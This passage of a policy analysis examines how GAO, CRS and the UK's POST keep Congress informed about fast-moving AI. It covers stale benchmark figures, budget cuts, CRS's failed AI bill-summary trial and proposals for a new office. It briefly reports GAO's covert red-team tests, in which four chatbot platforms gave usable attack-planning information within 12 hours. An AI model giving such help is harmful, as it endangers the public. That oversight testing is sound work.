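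A bigger problem is that the senators who asked how the United States compares with other nations have so far received only a method for making the comparison. Andrew Stavisky, an assistant director at GAO, wrote that the agency was already working on a second phase, according to MeriTalk, but did not say what it would contain or when it would be ready.

It is harder to tell when GAO began the cybersecurity assessment. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* gives the start date as May 2026, but the six months or so that this implies seems too short for GAO to hold a meeting of experts over several days, write the assessment and have it reviewed. GAO appears to number its jobs in the order it opens them, and this job has a lower number than the Spotlight on agents from September 2025, so GAO probably opened it at least eight months before the date EPTA gives.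 The assessment still includes an incident from June 2026, which shows that a long project can use recent evidence if the team keeps looking for it.

GAO gives no start date for the Spotlight. If a two-page paper takes about three months, the team began around June 2025.

CRS covers new policy very quickly but is much slower to cover the technology itself. It added a new White House policy on DNA orders to its biosecurity paper within 11 days. Its April 2025 overview of generative AI, however, cited the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, and in May 2026 CRS was still taking figures from the 2025 edition. An analyst can read an executive order on the day the president signs it, but CRS usually waits for somebody else to summarise the research on a model's abilities.

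POST's rapid response was also fairly quick, but a full POSTnote takes longer. POST allowed four to five months between announcing its POSTnote on the future of AI and publishing it.

These delays matter less than how long members keep using a paper. Suppose the longest task an AI agent can finish doubles in length every six months (an invented rate). If a paper's evidence is five months old on publication, agents can already finish tasks about 1.8 times as long as the paper reports, and a year later about seven times as long. If the office had published within 11 days of the evidence, the paper would still be wrong by a factor of about four after a year. Faster writing helps, but members also need someone to update the paper or tell them it is out of date.

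### The 30% figure, a year later

In its September 2025 Spotlight, GAO told Congress that the best agent in one study could complete only about 30% of software development tasks by itself. GAO did not name the study, but it is evidently *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which tests agents on the everyday work of a software company. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit for unfinished ones.

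The researchers first posted the study in December 2024, but Google didn't release Gemini 2.5 Pro until March 2025, so this result must come from a later version of the paper. GAO's evidence was therefore fairly recent when it published the Spotlight.

GAO described the evidence less well. It called all the tasks in *TheAgentCompany* software development, but they also include administrative work. If a test had 40 coding tasks and 60 administrative ones, an agent that finished 20 of the coding tasks and 10 of the administrative ones would score 30% overall but 50% on coding. A member who took the overall score for a coding score would misjudge how soon agents might replace programmers.

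By mid-2026 agents could do far more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that when progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one of METR's tests, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. They did significantly worse at work that requires strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an opponent's actions.

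METR's findings and the 30% figure aren't directly comparable. *TheAgentCompany* gives the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent finished, while METR describes how long the work would take a person. METR's strongest results also come from work that is easy to check. An agent copying a program can run both versions and see whether they behave alike, but it has no such test for deciding which of two job applicants to interview. A fair comparison would require running the newest agents on the tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted in 2025.

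Even without an exact comparison, the 30% figure is clearly a poor guide for a committee working in December 2026. GAO could have reduced the problem in 2025 by writing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that March, finished about 30% of a set of office and coding tasks. A later reader would then have known which model GAO meant and could have looked for results from newer ones.

### Fewer staff and an uncertain budget

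GAO's science team depends on the agency's budget, and the agency's main political dispute has little to do with science. GAO has accused the White House of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office replies that GAO has no authority over the administration. Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that the dispute has made GAO's funding a sticking point in a bill that usually causes little controversy.

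In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget almost in half. Democrats on the panel said the cut reflected White House anger over GAO's investigations, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*. Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025) reported that Senate appropriators left the budget unchanged. Congress ended up close to the Senate's figure, but much the same dispute began in 2026.

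| Fiscal year | House proposal for GAO | Senate proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $415 million | $811.9 million | About $812 million |
| 2027 | $611.9 million | $860 million | Undecided at the end of November 2026 |

The House committee approved its 2027 figure in May by 34 votes to 28, according to Legis1. The Senate figure comes from a draft that Republican appropriators released on 12 November, and it matches GAO's request. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November. A temporary measure keeps GAO's funding at its 2026 level until 11 December.

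Even the Senate's figure would leave GAO with fewer people. The agency's fiscal 2027 budget request would support 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. Under the House bill, GAO would lose roughly 1,000 jobs, according to an outside estimate that Legis1 quotes. If GAO spread those losses evenly, a science team of 175 would lose about 50 people. GAO could instead protect the team or cut it more deeply, and the published totals don't show which it would choose.

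Two years of threatened cuts can make it harder for GAO to hire, even if Congress rejects them. An AI specialist with other offers has reason to hesitate before joining an agency that may soon have to dismiss a quarter of its staff. GAO has also had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired as Comptroller General in 2025. In November 2026, Republicans were trying to confirm a successor before Democrats took over the Senate.

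Jennifer Franks, GAO's acting chief technology officer, said in October that the agency has to do more with less, according to FedScoop's *GAO cyber chief eyes workforce investments as watchdog does more with less*. The losses she has described are mainly in GAO's information technology unit. They may slow analysts who need secure systems or new software, but they don't show that the science team has lost its AI expertise.

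The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has faced less disruption, but its funding has not been generous. Its parent, the Library of Congress, asked for $931.4 million for fiscal 2027, 3.8% more than in 2026, according to testimony by the acting Librarian, Newlen (2026). CRS spends 94% of its own budget on personnel, Citizen Portal reports, so it has little else to cut when money is short. If the analyst Laurie Harris left, CRS would also need someone else to update many of its AI papers.

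POST's fellows leave after three months, so the office may lose much of what they have learned about AI soon after it publishes their briefings.

### Models the offices cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so an office that can test only public models will always be somewhat behind. With the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the outside group METR examined the companies' most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how they were being used. None of the three legislative offices is known to have had similar access, and even GAO cannot demand it from developers.

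GAO's 2026 tests of chatbots show that an office can test AI safeguards without special access. Its investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, then tested them covertly. They obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The tests gave Congress an alternative to its usual reliance on developers' descriptions of their own safeguards.

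GAO's tests covered only products publicly available in spring 2026, and companies may have changed their safeguards by the time the results came out. GAO dated the report 16 October but did not release it until 18 November. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the platforms.

Rules on evidence also slow the offices down. A POST fellow who hears about an important result has to wait until the researcher publishes it. GAO's source checks and outside reviews add to its delays. CRS relies on its own reviewers, which is probably one reason it can revise a paper within days.

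The offices should not drop these rules just to publish faster. Claims about new AI models are often wrong or incomplete, and a member who repeats a false one at a hearing may trust the office less afterwards. It would be better to apply the full process to the main paper and publish short, dated updates on test results, with a plain warning that fewer people have checked them.

### What happened when CRS tried AI

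AI might help the offices keep up with AI. CRS has tried using it for bill summaries, which briefly describe what each bill would do. About 12 CRS analysts write them, and members introduce roughly 17,000 bills in a typical cycle, according to Citizen Portal. If a cycle is a two-year Congress with about 500 working days, each analyst would need to write almost three summaries a day to cover every bill. CRS gives priority to bills that reach the floor and summarizes about 97% of them, so most of the backlog is bills that never reach the floor.

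Over two years, CRS tested six models on about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee on 25 June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) describes members as stunned. According to Legis1, the models had produced 3,000 summaries, so fewer than 90 met the standards.

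Representative Julie Johnson concluded that policymakers should not have a false sense of security about AI's accuracy. That is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence about the AI models available in June 2026. It combined results from six models over two years, while models were improving a great deal. If the first five had failed almost every time and the newest had succeeded on 15% of its summaries, the overall rate could still have been under 3%. Donfried's testimony, as reported, did not include a separate figure for each model.

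The results also depend on the pass mark. An accurate, clear summary with one loaded word might fail on objectivity, although an editor could fix it in a minute. CRS would learn more by comparing how long an analyst takes to correct an AI draft with how long she takes to write a summary herself. It would also help to know how many human first drafts would pass the same test.

Donfried asked for a recurring $1.6 million to hire five data scientists and AI developers and to pay for more specialised models that can handle confidential information. CRS might be able to train such a model on legislative data. Separately, the Library of Congress requested $5.4 million for its own AI platform, which would serve CRS and help organise the library's collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). At the start of December, Congress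 was still funding the legislative branch at 2026 levels, so CRS had presumably not received the extra money.

CRS also plans a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027. Developers will probably replace the models behind these products during the trial. CRS could test each new model on the same set of bills, so that members could see how the results change. A single average at the end would have the same weakness as the 3% figure.

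Better bill summaries would free some staff, but the 12 people who write them are probably not the analysts who follow frontier AI. A tool that tracked new test results, or flagged old figures in published papers, would help those analysts more. Donfried said CRS already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyse public comments on regulations.

Members and their staff already use AI. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use it, after a summary of one of her amendments went to the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" in it. During the hearing, Representative Greg Murphy asked an AI tool whether AI should replace CRS and got the answer "probably not".

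Donfried argued that chatbots may give the fastest answer but CRS gives one that members can trust. That argument is good for questions about the law but less convincing for questions about what the newest models can do, if the CRS paper relies on a year-old index and a chatbot can search for results from last week.

### What members have done with the work

Senator Maggie Hassan is the clearest public example of a legislator using this work. She requested GAO's chatbot tests, and when GAO released them in November 2026, she called on Congress to pass legislation on AI safety threats. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and, according to MeriTalk, plans an early hearing on AI's dangers to national security and essential services.

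This is good evidence that the tests gave her something to use, but much weaker evidence that they changed her mind, since she was already concerned enough to request them. GAO's results will be more than six months old by the time of the hearing. Her committee could ask the companies what they have changed since the tests, or ask GAO to repeat them.

GAO's experts also give evidence in person. In September 2025, Carol Harris, a director in its information technology team, testified to a House subcommittee about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and GAO published her statement in *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025). A witness can update an old report and answer questions the report did not cover. Because AI changes so quickly, testimony may be more useful to a committee than the report itself.

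Members have kept asking the offices for more work on AI. Nextgov reported that Representative August Pfluger asked GAO to review how hostile groups use AI as a weapon. In Britain, POST's research came up in the 2025 debate on AI in schools.

Bills that changed because of one of these publications are much harder to find. A member who drops a bad clause after a call with an analyst leaves no public trace, and CRS's memoranda are confidential. The public examples therefore probably understate how much members use the offices, especially CRS. These examples are also mostly about existing harms and uses, such as unsafe chatbots and AI in schools, rather than what future models may be able to do.

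### A separate office, or stronger existing ones

The best-known proposal for Congress is to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment or create something like it. Supporters such as the Bipartisan Policy Center have argued that Congress needs more expertise than GAO's science team provides. The usual reply is that GAO and CRS already fill the role. This argument is stronger than it was in 1995, when the office closed, because GAO now has its own science team and regularly publishes technology assessments.

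A new office would not necessarily be faster. Critics of the old one complained that its reports took too long to keep up with legislation, and a successor would need time to hire people and earn the trust of both parties. If speed is the main concern, the same money would probably produce results sooner at GAO or CRS.

A better reason for a separate office is to keep it out of GAO's budget disputes. The science team is part of GAO, so a House member who cuts GAO's budget to punish it for its rulings on withheld spending also puts the team's funding at risk. The House committee's 2027 bill would cut GAO's budget by about $200 million, more than nine times the Office of Technology Assessment's largest annual budget, before adjusting for inflation. But a small office with its own budget line is easy to abolish, as Congress showed when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

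The 2019 review for Congress proposed a smaller body, an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. An adviser who could tell a committee within a week which tests of a new model to take seriously might reduce delay more than another office that writes long reports. But one adviser cannot be an expert in everything, so her usefulness would depend largely on whether she could call on specialists at GAO and CRS.

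People also disagree about who should own the tools. Legis1 reports that First Branch Forecast has questioned whether Congress should leave its data and technology with the major AI companies. A system inside Congress could protect confidential questions, but it would be expensive to build and might soon fall behind commercial products. If the offices came to depend on one of the AI companies they write about for their daily work, they would have a conflict of interest.

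Congress could require developers to give GAO access to unreleased models. GAO already has experience of testing, and its independence from the president would help Congress check the executive's own tests. But access would achieve little unless GAO also had more technical staff and strict security. GAO could start more cheaply by sending an analyst to observe tests that METR or a government institute was already running, if the companies agreed.

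Some improvements need no new law or money. Each office could begin every AI paper with the date it stopped collecting evidence and the names of the newest models that evidence covers. It could also set a date for deciding whether to update the paper, withdraw it or add a warning. A new member who saw even a one-line warning on POST's January 2024 policy note would know to look for something more recent.
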